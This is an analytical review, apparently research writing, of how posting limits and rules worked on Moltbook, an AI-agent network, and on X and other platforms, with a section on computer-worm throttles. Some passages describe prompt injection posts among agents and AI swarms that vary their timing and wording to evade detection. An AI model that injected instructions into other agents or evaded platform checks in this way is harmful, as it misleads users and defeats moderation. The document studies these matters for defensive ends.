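Zerhoudi and colleagues think the comment limit had no visible effect because a wave of new agents swamped the timing data. A simpler explanation is that the server didn't enforce the limit. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) identifies four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments between them, nearly all on 5 February, five days after the limit appeared in the instructions. That is roughly 30,000 comments per account in one day, or 300 times the daily limit. Another account wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours, typically about two seconds apart, though the rule required a gap of 20 seconds.

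After the switch to more frequent check-ins, the median wait for a post's first comment unexpectedly rose from 36 seconds to 51, and the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to a surge in posts that commenters couldn't keep up with.

Much of that surge was cryptocurrency transactions rather than conversation. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, examined 2.19 million posts and found that 62.8% were such transactions, mainly orders to "mint" tokens. A minting order is a short line of code. An outside program reads it from the site and credits tokens to the account that posted it. Outside developers, not Moltbook, created this scheme.

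Only 8.2% of these transactional posts received a comment, compared with 61.3% of ordinary ones. At those rates, about 32% of all posts would receive a comment in any week when 55% were transactional, however often agents checked in. This doesn't explain why the rate was as high as 90% before, but it makes the fall weak evidence about the effect of the new schedule.

### The caps on new agents

In the study, the first-day caps cut new agents' activity on their first day by 88%. Posts hardly changed, falling from 3.78 per agent to 3.57. All other actions, mainly comments, fell from about 29.1 per agent to about 0.4.

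Neither of the later figures looks like the result of a cap. New agents averaged 3.57 posts, so many must have exceeded the limit of three. The 20-comment cap could have pulled the average number of comments below 20 by stopping a few accounts from writing thousands, but it couldn't have brought the average down to 0.4 unless hardly any of the newcomers were going to comment anyway.

The agents that joined before and after the caps were probably very different groups. Ayan found that 73,750 agents posted for the first time on 9 February, the day after the caps appeared, and that 96% of that day's posts were transactional. An account set up to collect tokens doesn't need to comment on anything. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only 68,629 new agents in the whole week after the change, so their data must miss part of the rush. Even so, their count had nearly tripled from 24,478 the week before.

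The week before the caps also included the flood of comments on 5 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded up to 2.2 million comments in a day around then, and fewer than 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February. About 33,800 agents were active on 11 February, which works out at less than 0.3 comments each. This total includes older agents, to which the caps did not apply. Commenting had collapsed across the site, and new agents were no exception. (Some of the collapse could also reflect comments that the researchers' software failed to collect.)

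The caps may still have had some effect, and an agent's first day was a sensible time to apply them. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Let There Be Claws* that the median account was active for just 2.48 minutes during the site's first 12 days. For most accounts, a first-day limit therefore covered, in practice, all of their activity. A better test would check whether the agents that stayed became more active as soon as their first 24 hours were over.

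### The ban on crypto promotion

The ban on crypto promotion was a sentence added to the skill file, and it applied only to the main forum. Crypto posts there fell by 83%, but their share of the forum's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so other posts must have fallen nearly as much.

Based on the two shares, non-crypto posts fell 79%, from about 35,300 a day before the ban to 7,500 after it. If crypto posts had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 5,100 a day instead of 4,167. The ban can therefore account for a reduction of about 18% relative to other posts, and the rest of the 83% fall in crypto posts reflects a general drop in activity after the token rush.

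Crypto's share of the forum fell further, to 15.1% in the week before 25 February. The ban might have taken time to work, or interest in minting might have faded. The next week the share rebounded to 53.1%, with the ban still in place. Over the 78 days to mid-April, Gautam and colleagues classed 64.1% of all posts on the site as related to crypto, using a fairly broad set of keywords.

### The puzzle check

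From 25 February, an agent had to solve a disguised maths problem before its post became visible. The check is roughly a CAPTCHA in reverse, since it should stop simple scripts but not language models. In the following week, posts per day rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that the check had failed to reduce spam.

But their count includes posts that nobody could see. The share of posts that had passed the check fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, and the share still waiting rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, a study that ran its own agents on Moltbook, confirms that a post stays invisible if the agent fails the puzzle or runs out of time.

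Multiplying the two sets of figures gives about 7,300 visible posts a day before the change and 8,700 after it, an increase of 19% rather than 160%. Whether the check worked depends on how much of the spam was visible, and the overall spam rate doesn't measure that. Scripts may well have been producing far more posts than before, with the puzzle stopping most of them.

The comparison has two other problems. The same update loosened the rules on following other agents, which Zerhoudi and colleagues think widened the audience for marginal content. Also, 10.9% of posts from the week before had failed a check, so Moltbook was presumably running some form of the puzzle before the instructions mentioned it.

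### The new check-in routine

Around 1 March, Moltbook replaced its eight-step routine with a four-step one. Under the new routine, agents were to reply to comments on their own posts first, upvote whatever they enjoyed, and not post merely because some time had passed. Posts per day fell by 48%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute directly to the last of these instructions.

That fall was measured from the surge that followed the puzzle check, and the new level of 17,616 posts a day was still 45% higher than the level before the surge. Gautam and colleagues found that the site usually had between 12,000 and 35,000 posts a day after the February rush, so the figures before and after the fall are both within its normal range. With only four days of data afterwards, the fall could easily be ordinary variation.

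The dates are also uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the redesign at about 1 March but split their data at 5 March, when the Wayback Machine first captured the new file. If agents started using the file around 1 March, the "before" period includes several days of the new routine.

### Hard constraints and soft guidance

Zerhoudi and colleagues count the new routine among the hard constraints that worked, but its instruction about posting was only advice. The crypto ban was also just text. The comment limit, a precise numerical rule, had no visible effect. They seem to have classified changes as hard or soft partly by whether a large shift in the data followed.

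They also argue that agents ignore general advice but follow it once it becomes an explicit step in their routine. The March redesign tested this directly, and the results were weak. Agents took part in 12.7% of the discussions under their own posts, compared with 13.1% before. The share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%, and the share of comments with one rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that last change as a 10.7% increase, which is correct but makes it sound larger than it is.

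By the spring, Moltbook's server was evidently refusing some actions that broke its rate limits. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that once the study's agents reached those limits, their scheduled sessions kept running but nothing more appeared on the site. This is an incidental remark in a one-week study, not a measurement of how well the limits worked. Still, it is better evidence of a binding limit than most of the before-and-after figures, because the limit held even though the agents kept trying.

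Moltbook's operators could easily have tested its written rules properly. Each agent downloads its instructions from the server, so the operators could have sent a new version to a random half of the agents and the old version to the rest. They would have learned more from a week of this test than from all six comparisons.

### How much harmful content there was, and who posted it

Zerhoudi and colleagues rated 27.6% of about 2.5 million posts and comments as harmful: 3.1% as toxic, 17.3% as manipulative and 7.2% as malicious, a category that includes scams and instructions for abuse. They started from 44,376 labelled posts, and software gave every other item the label of the examples it most resembled.

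*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) reports that an earlier study of about 44,000 posts found 27% to be harmful. The two figures are probably not independent, since Zerhoudi and colleagues used the earlier study's categories and apparently its labelled posts. The "manipulative" category is also very broad, covering 38% of everything agents wrote about their own identity or consciousness. Without it, the harmful share is about 10%.

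Ten of the 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of the harmful items. Only 19.9% of malicious comments appeared under malicious posts, which suggests that accounts were adding this content to discussions rather than picking it up from them.

This makes a strong case for rate limits on individual accounts. Had Moltbook enforced its limit of 100 comments a day, those ten accounts could have written about 40,000 comments over the 40 days. They produced 141,258 harmful items. If nearly all of these were comments, the limit would have removed at least 70% of them, or about 15% of all harmful items on the site. This assumes the owners would not have spread their activity across more accounts, which would have been easy because registration took a single automated request.

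### Whether negativity and propaganda spread between agents

The best study of contagion on Moltbook is *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026), which examines emotional tone. It used software to label 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. The software's labels matched human judgement on 84% of a test sample.

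Negative posts attracted 1.54 comments on average, 3.6 times as many as neutral ones. The replies were mostly not negative, though:

| Tone of the original | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

Ben chaabane and colleagues describe this as negative attention followed by neutralisation. That fairly describes a typical reply, but some negativity did carry over. When they shuffled the replies at random among the originals, 19.6% of replies to negative content were negative, about ten percentage points below the actual share. Removing the most active tenth of agents reduced the actual share to 23.5%, which suggests that a minority of very busy accounts produced much of the excess.

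Negative posts also received more replies in total. Agents may have answered them calmly on average, but combining the two results gives about 0.46 negative replies per negative post and about 0.07 per neutral post, a sixfold difference.

The archive behind the study is missing most comments. It contains about 0.5 comments per post, whereas Ayan's collection, which covers a shorter period, has 5.1. The 0.46 figure is therefore unreliable as a reproduction number and does not show that negativity dies out quickly. The comparison between negative and neutral posts is more reliable than the figure for either group alone.

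There is better evidence that reply chains were short. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 85.6% of discussions with at least one comment never went beyond direct replies to the post. However, an agent could also read a negative post and then write a new post of its own, which studies of replies would not detect.

Ben Chaabane and colleagues looked for this slower kind of spread by comparing the average tone of posts with the tone of comments on the same day and the next day. The correlations were almost identical, at 0.55 and 0.54, which they interpreted as little evidence that tone spread over time. But many agents were checking the site every 30 minutes, so any spread among them would mostly have happened within a day, and this test couldn't distinguish same-day spread from agents reacting to the same events.

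Jose and colleagues found a similar pattern for political propaganda, which they defined as political content that uses rhetorical techniques to push an agenda. It made up 1% of 673,127 posts up to early March. Only 1.5% of agents posted any, and 50 accounts wrote about half of it. A language model labelled the posts, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of two human experts.

About 6.6% of comments on propaganda posts were also propaganda, compared with 2.1% under ordinary posts. Propaganda posts that drew a response had about eight comments each, so they received about half a propaganda comment on average. Most of the comments (69%) were neither political nor propaganda. As with the harmful items, a few prolific accounts mattered more than other agents joining in.

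Agents might also pass on instructions, which would be more dangerous. Gautam and colleagues searched for set phrases and flagged 9,247 posts, or 0.35% of the total, that seemed to contain prompt injection, meaning text designed to make an AI system that reads it follow the writer's commands. This method would miss subtler attempts and include some harmless discussion of the subject. The count also doesn't show how many agents obeyed or whether any repeated the instructions to others, so it isn't enough to estimate a reproduction number for this kind of attack.

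### People behind the accounts

All these results are harder to interpret because people were steering many of the accounts. Li reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents registered at the time. A flaw in the site also let people post directly as any agent.

Li tried to identify autonomous accounts by their timing. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person will post irregularly. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a value below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% had a value above 1, which Li classed as human-influenced. None of six widely reported phenomena, including an invented religion and manifestos against humanity,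 began with a clearly autonomous account.

These percentages are doubtful because Li's measure classes a script that works in bursts as "human". Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts still posting at the end of their study had irregular timing, but many of these typically left less than a minute between actions, which is plainly automated.

Li's main check on the method was the 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Most accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that people came back first. But Li also attributes a high rate of regular posting over the next few days to agents on timers resuming before people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

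Zerhoudi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about ownership. They found that 99.99% of the X accounts linked to agents controlled exactly one agent, and inferred that there were no bot farms. But under Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026), each X account could claim only one agent, so the finding mostly reflects the rule. Someone who wanted many agents could have opened many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 71% had a default picture and no description, which is consistent with people having done so.

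The four accounts behind the February comment flood also seem to belong to one operator. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. The four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's sample, although the sample covers only a small fraction of the comments from those days.

It is therefore unclear whether the rule changes altered the behaviour of the agents or of their owners. Owners probably started the token rush by configuring their agents to mint, and it may have ended when they lost interest. Two accounts may post similar content because one person directs both, not because one agent influenced the other. This uncertainty matters less for the findings about volume and concentration, since a flood of comments is a problem whoever started it. But Moltbook is weak evidence of how agents would respond to limits without human direction.

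### After Meta bought the site

Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed sum on 10 March 2026 and hired its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, Fortune (2026) reported. Within a week, new terms made owners fully responsible for what their agents did and set a minimum age of 13, according to Digital Today. The earlier terms had described agents as responsible for their own posts, with owners expected to monitor them.

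One user reported that Meta had also cancelled every agent's access key, requiring owners to accept the new terms and verify they were human before their agents could return. That would add considerable friction for the owners rather than the agents. If this happened, it had no dramatic effect on the number of posts. Gautam and colleagues found no visible break when Meta took over, and a median of 20,421 posts a day in March and April.

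Activity declined somewhat later in the spring. The archive grew by about 12,700 posts a day between mid-April and early May, near the bottom of its earlier range. The site was still busy in the summer, and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) counts 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments by the end of July.

Very few new agents were arriving by then. Gautam and colleagues counted about 176,000 posting agents by mid-April, and De Marzo and colleagues' figure for October is only about 9,000 higher, though the two studies collected their data differently. Limits that apply only on an agent's first day can't do much on a site with so few newcomers, so limits on established accounts now matter more. No published study seems to have examined whether any rule introduced under Meta has changed what those accounts do.

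## AI-run accounts on networks built for people

AI agents on networks such as X and LinkedIn address people, who often can't tell that an AI runs the account, whereas agents on Moltbook mostly addressed one another. Limits on forwarding do little to stop an operator with enough accounts, because those accounts can post a message many times and make it look popular without anyone forwarding it. Platforms have instead tried to limit how much each account can post and to remove accounts that post automatically.

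Plenty of AI-written content has nothing to do with such campaigns. The detection company Pangram estimated that 41% of long LinkedIn posts show signs of AI writing (Hutchinson, 2026, *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*). Many of those posts presumably come from people who asked a chatbot for help and posted the result themselves.

### How a few operators can look like a crowd

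Replying is the easiest way for an account with no followers to find an audience, since anyone who opens a popular post may see the replies below it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that automated replies on X used to appear seconds after a popular post. Replying early helps because interest in a post fades quickly.

Older bots could be detected because they repeated the same text. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of "malicious AI swarms" that would not repeat themselves in this way. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of personas, test many versions of a message and spread whichever worked best.

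The accounts can also endorse one another. People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to believe it, so a group of apparently independent accounts can persuade them even without evidence. In the branching model, a share by a fake account reaches no real person if only other fake accounts follow it. But fake likes and shares can still raise R by making real users more willing to pass a message on and by leading ranking software to show it to more of them.

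Bots can also inflate view counts, which makes influence campaigns harder to assess because views are the usual measure of reach. Russian operators were using bots this way on invented posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates before the 2026 midterms, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

Much of the concern about swarms is still about the future. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from simple botnets and from fake personas that people direct. It finds that the components of swarms are already emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

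### How many people the known campaigns reached

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian. Both reached real audiences, mostly by means other than automated posting.

The Russian campaign ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. Its operators used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of these falsehoods spread far enough for fact-checkers to examine them and officials to deny them, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI placed the campaign in Category 5 of the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Bot Mutiny's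 *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that it was the first campaign at that level that OpenAI had disrupted.

The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, though that is its potential audience, not the number of people who read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

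A rate limit might have restricted the least successful part of the Iranian campaign, but no plausible cap would have stopped the articles, because each invented journalist published about one a month.

Other recent campaigns reached fewer people, as far as anyone can tell.

| Campaign | Reported audience |
| --- | --- |
| Russian promotion of the "International Burke Institute" (August 2026) | Few views for a typical post; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers; low Category 3 |
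| Chinese-origin campaign against US data centres (June 2026) | No evidence of meaningful spread beyond its own activity |
| Focus Lens News (undated) | 17,000 followers on X; little sign that real people shared its content; low Category 2 |

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the first, and Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank* gives that campaign's audience figures. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers the second. Even the 17,000 followers of Focus Lens News may not have chosen to follow it. The account was created in 2014 under a different name, and OpenAI considers its history typical of a hijacked account.

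In August 2026, X reported a much larger network of about 200,000 accounts that it suspected were Chinese. Only about 200 of them (0.1%) had posted in ways that could influence US debate on AI and energy policy, according to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). This content had an audience of "thousands of followers", according to the headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) notes that X did not say what the other accounts were doing.

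The size of this network is not in itself a sign of AI. Twitter suspended a Chinese network of about the same size in 2019, well before chatbots could run convincing accounts. In 2020 it disclosed another, in which about 150,000 accounts amplified 23,750 core ones. Having many accounts did not guarantee influence then either. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

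These cases probably understate what AI-run campaigns can do, because OpenAI can report only on operators who used its models and got caught. A careful operator can run an open-weight model privately. Still, the record so far offers little evidence that posting more is enough to reach more people. The most successful campaign relied on forged documents and unwitting employees.

### X's action against chatbot replies

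X took several steps against automated replies in 2026. In January it cut off apps that paid users to post, and its head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed those apps for a great deal of AI-written reply spam, ForkLog reported.

On 23 February, X changed the rules of its API, the interface that outside software uses to post on the site. A program can now reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts. Enterprise customers and apps that X classes as public utilities are exempt. The change does not affect original posts by automated accounts.

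The February rule allows no uninvited replies, so running more accounts doesn't increase the total as it would under an ordinary cap. Fake accounts can summon one another, but this only lets them reply under their own posts, which gives them no access to anyone else's audience. The rule covers only software that uses the API, so a program can avoid it by operating the website through a browser, as a person would. X bans this, but has to detect it to enforce the ban.

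X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July, according to *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026). Bier said that using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop" went against the company's mission. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) reports that X posted live updates on the campaign for 24 hours, showing how the spam evolved and how the company responded. The February rule had already blocked uninvited replies through the ordinary API, so many of the spammers still active in July had probably moved to browser automation or had never used the API.

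The 42,000 figure is a count of accounts, so it doesn't show how much automated replying fell. If each account had sent 200 replies a day, the current limit for accounts that don't pay, the removals would have stopped 8.4 million replies a day. The real number could be far lower, and operators may have replaced the removed accounts. One user welcomed the removals but still saw so many automated replies that there seemed to be "millions more left".

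Another user complained about accounts that automate only some of their replies. These are harder to deal with because removing one also silences the person who uses it the rest of the time.

### Posting limits at X, Reddit and Bluesky

X limits unverified accounts to 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, divided into smaller half-hourly limits. Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day* reported in May 2026 that the previous limit was 2,400 posts a day. Any account can send up to 500 direct messages and follow up to 400 accounts a day. The change could well be both a move against bots and spam, as Social Media Today presented it, and another incentive to pay for verification, as Engadget saw it.

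X's *Automation rules*, last updated in April 2026, add conditions for automated accounts:

- An AI reply bot needs X's written approval in advance.
- It may reply only to people who have asked for contact, and only once per interaction.
- Automated likes are forbidden, but automated reposts are allowed if they are not bulk or spammy.
- One operator may not run several accounts for substantially the same purpose.

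X also tells developers to label automated accounts, name the operator in the profile and link each account to one that a person manages. An influence campaign will ignore these rules, but they still help against it because X can remove an unlabelled bot without deciding whether its posts are true.

Reddit and Bluesky have published limits on their APIs that are much looser than X's daily cap. From July 2023, Reddit allowed each app with free access 100 requests a minute. Bluesky introduced a points system the same year, with 35,000 points a day per account and three points for each new post, like or follow. That allows up to 11,666 posts a day, more than 200 times X's limit for unverified accounts. Either company may have changed its numbers since. Limits this high mainly protect servers from overload. Against spam, Reddit relies more on enforcement, which it has recently stepped up for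 AI-generated material, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*

### The arithmetic of account splitting

If a platform caps each account's daily posts, an operator's total allowance grows in proportion to the number of accounts it runs. A cap of three posts on an account's first day, like Moltbook's, still lets 1,000 new accounts make 3,000 posts. At X's limits, a network of 200,000 unverified accounts could publish 10 million original posts and 40 million replies a day.

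X's cut from 2,400 posts a day looks severe, but an operator can restore the old volume with 48 accounts that post or 12 that reply. Whether that matters depends on what an account costs. If an account costs a dollars and survives for L days, the cost of each post is

cost per post = a / (c × L)

Suppose an account costs $1 and lasts 20 days. At 50 posts a day, each post costs a tenth of a cent. Cutting the cap to five posts a day raises this to one cent, and so does removing the account after two days instead of 20. The lower cap would inconvenience a lot of ordinary users, while faster removal affects them only when the platform removes a real user's account by mistake. So a platform that can detect fake accounts quickly gets the same deterrent with less disruption to ordinary users.

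Limits on an account's first day do not affect accounts that already exist. In January 2026, Bier said that the Chinese government floods X's search results with pornography during political unrest, using five to ten million accounts that it registered before X tightened sign-up. Under the current cap, five million accounts could publish 250 million original posts a day.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reputation systems for AI agents, which give new accounts very little influence. Enough new accounts can still outweigh established members, because m accounts with a small weight w each have a combined weight of about m × w. A waiting period does little to stop a patient attacker. The paper recommends limits on how fast anyone can create accounts, registration costs for each operator, and software that looks for suspicious patterns.

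Pattern detection can find accounts that stay well below a volume cap. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) looked for coordinated accounts on a platform for AI agents and flagged 115,232 out of 174,458. Only 410 stood out for their number of posts, while 98,504 had posted three or more times in a row less than a second apart and 80,960 had published near-identical text. A cap on daily volume would have missed nearly all of the flagged accounts, though a minimum gap between posts would have slowed most of them.

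The researchers checked 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged 94% of the flags correct. If that rate held for all the flags, about 6,900 would be wrong, and on a network for people, a real user could lose an account over each error. Rapid posting also proves that a program is posting but not that one operator controls several accounts. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to vary their timing and wording to avoid these checks.

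### Do many voices persuade better than one?

A per-account cap might make campaigns more effective by pushing operators to get around it with many accounts. If people are persuaded by the number of separate voices, a thousand accounts that each post three times could be more persuasive than one account that posts 3,000 times, because they look like a crowd rather than a nuisance.

*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) tested the effect of coordination on simulated users, which were language models that read a feed and voted on one another's posts. In real campaigns, this effect is hard to separate from those of volume and reach. With exposure held equal, a message from several sources had no reliable advantage over the same message from one, though the agents' wording became more alike as they read the feed.

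This suggests that total exposure matters more than how many accounts provide it. If so, limiting an operator's combined output would be more useful than limiting each account. But the result applies to language models, not people, and a null result in a simulation can't rule out a modest effect.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether rate limits reduce the effect of an AI swarm on either people or agents. Researchers could test this in simulation with the simulator presented in *IO Factory* (2026), which lets them build an AI-run influence campaign and compare interventions against it. An informative test would give the operator a fixed budget and measure how many simulated users change their minds. It would also let the operator buy more accounts when the cap is lowered, because otherwise almost any cap would appear to work.

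### Charging for posts

Operators can't reduce a per-post fee by spreading their posts across more accounts. X already charges developers $0.015 for a post through its API and $0.20 for one that contains a link, according to the posting service OpenTweet. At those prices, 10 million posts a day would cost $150,000, or $2 million if they all contained links. But the fee doesn't apply to posts made through browser automation or by hand.

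Charging everyone would close that gap, but a fee that deters a government would exclude most of the public. Schroeder and colleagues suggest a symbolic subscription, which would charge for each account instead of each post. This should hurt botnets that need hundreds of thousands of accounts but hardly affect a campaign with seven fake journalists. Payment details can also identify people who need to post anonymously. And when a subscription buys a higher posting limit, as on X, a well-funded operator can pay to post more.

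### Limits per person instead of per account

If a platform could link every account to the person or company behind it, it could apply one cap to each operator. With a cap of 50 posts, an operator with 200,000 accounts would have the same allowance as an operator with one.

Identifiers for agents are one proposal for creating that link, and X's rule that bots must name their operators is a simple version. But identifiers help only if an operator can't easily obtain many of them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a public standard for registering AI agents on blockchains. The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but groups of reviewers easily got around this by using other addresses, and they mass-produced ratings. After the researchers removed the suspicious ratings, many agents had no valid ones left.

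Another proposal is to require proof that a person is behind each account. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes timed tasks that people can solve and machines rarely can, which each account would have to pass again each period. If one person can pass k tasks per period, then m people can maintain at most m × k accounts. If a person can pass 60 tasks an hour and each account must pass one an hour, a network of 200,000 accounts would need more than 3,300 people working at any given time. Paying them would be expensive but not impossible for a government. The proposal also depends on AI systems continuing to fail the tasks, which looks optimistic given how quickly they have improved. Ordinary users would also face a test every hour.

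Checking identity documents or biometrics once is less of a nuisance, but Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge serious objections. Millions of people online have no identification, biometric data creates privacy risks, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules may deter bots, but they endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The Chinese activists whose posts are buried under spam on X are among the people who would benefit most from fewer bots and be most at risk if a platform recorded their names.

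Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour "verified-yet-anonymous" posting, with repeated checks to catch hijacked accounts. For example, an outside body could confirm that someone is a real person and issue a cryptographic credential that proves this to the platform without revealing a name. The platform could then limit each credential. Users would still have to trust whoever checked their documents, and operators could rent credentials from people who needed the money, since the Russian campaign in Latin America easily found people to work for it.

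A platform could also limit groups of accounts without identifying anyone, by tying what they can do to the trust that others place in them. *AgentValve* (2026) tests this idea for payments between AI agents, with up to 10,000 fake agents added to a network. Under an ordinary cap of C per agent, m fakes could together spend m × C. AgentValve instead limits the total that can flow across the links between honest agents and the fake group, so the fakes could spend only C in total, however many there were.

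A social network could do the equivalent by letting an account reach strangers only as far as established users vouch for it. An operator could still trick real users into vouching for its accounts, but it would have to do so repeatedly to gain much reach. The limit would mainly burden newcomers, including real people who join to report something urgent and know nobody on the site.

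## Limits on automated systems: computer worms, trading and agent software

Researchers have measured the effects of several older limits on automated systems, but they have hardly begun to do so for limits on AI agents. In the early 2000s, security researchers were already slowing computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help. A worm is a simpler target than a network of fake accounts, whose operator can respond to a tighter posting limit by opening more accounts. US stock exchanges have had rules for halting trading in a falling market since 1988, and much of the trading these rules now halt is automated.

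### The virus throttle

In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Matthew Williamson, a researcher at HP Labs in Bristol, proposed holding back worms by limiting a computer's connections to new machines. He observed that an infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes new connections slowly and mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. The limit should therefore slow a worm while barely affecting ordinary use.

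Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built such a limit and tested it on real worms. Their throttle keeps a "working set" of up to five addresses that the computer has recently contacted. When a program asks for a connection, one of three things happens:

- If the address is in the working set, the connection goes through immediately.
- If it isn't, but the set has a free place, the connection also goes through and the address joins the set.
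- If the set is full, the request waits in a delay queue.

Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the front of the queue, along with any others for the same address. That address then replaces the oldest one in the working set. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections from the machine.

The throttle therefore adds friction up to a point and then imposes a complete stop. Twycross and Williamson delayed requests instead of refusing them so that a false alarm would make the user wait only briefly. In normal use, the queue rarely held more than a handful of requests.

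A worm that tries r new machines a second adds about r − 1 requests to the queue each second, so it should fill the queue in 100/(r − 1) seconds. The table compares this prediction with some of the measured times.

| Program | New connections tried per second | Predicted time to stop | Measured time to stop | Connections that got out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.3 s | 5.44 s | 5 |
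| Test worm | 40 | 2.6 s | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 1.0 s | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.8 s | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.5 s | 0.02 s | 0 |
| SQL Slammer | 850 | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0 |

The prediction worked well for the slower worms. The faster worms filled the queue much sooner than predicted, perhaps because they sent their attempts in bursts. The throttle also counts each repeated attempt to reach the same address as a new request, which fills the queue faster.

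By the same formula, the queue never grows if a worm tries one new machine a second or fewer, so the throttle never stops it. This is the throttle's main weakness, since such a worm could still try up to 86,400 machines a day.

In preliminary tests on the computers of 2003, the throttle didn't seem to bother users. Researchers who installed it on their own machines reported no problems. When the team ran recorded traffic from HP's internal network through a simulated throttle, it flagged none of the legitimate traffic as a worm.

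### What happened when only some machines had the throttle

Twycross and Williamson also released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 computers and varied how many of them had the throttle. They ran each setup ten times.

| Machines with the throttle | Spread of Nimda | Worm traffic, compared with no throttles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All 16 machines in just over 20 minutes | 100% |
| 25% | Time changed only slightly | About 75% |
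| 50% | Time changed only slightly | Less than half |
| 75% | About half the machines in the same time; not all 16 after 70 minutes | About 10% |
| All | No spread | Quickly fell to zero |

Installing the throttle on half the machines hardly delayed the worm because the throttle stops a worm from leaving a machine but not from entering it. The unprotected machines could still infect all the others. This also gives an owner little selfish reason to install the throttle, since most of the benefit goes to other people.

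The branching model leads to the same conclusion. If a fraction f of machines cannot pass the worm on, R falls to (1 − f) times its previous value. For a worm with an R of 10, covering half the machines reduces R to 5, and covering three-quarters reduces it to 2.5. The worm keeps growing until coverage exceeds 90%. Partial coverage looks much more effective at reducing traffic, because each throttled machine sends less whether or not the others are throttled. This mattered because worms of the time often did their damage by overloading networks.

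A network of 16 machines is far too small to show how long a throttle would delay a worm on the whole internet. The best-known estimate comes from *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, by Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues. They put Nimda's rate at about 400 new machines a second, so a limit of one a second would slow it by a factor of 400, turning a one-day outbreak into one lasting over a year. Twycross and Williamson give Nimda's rate as 120 in one place and around 200 in another, which would reduce the factor to 120 or around 200. The calculation also assumes that every machine has the throttle, and Balthrop and colleagues acknowledge that a worm would spread more easily if only some did.

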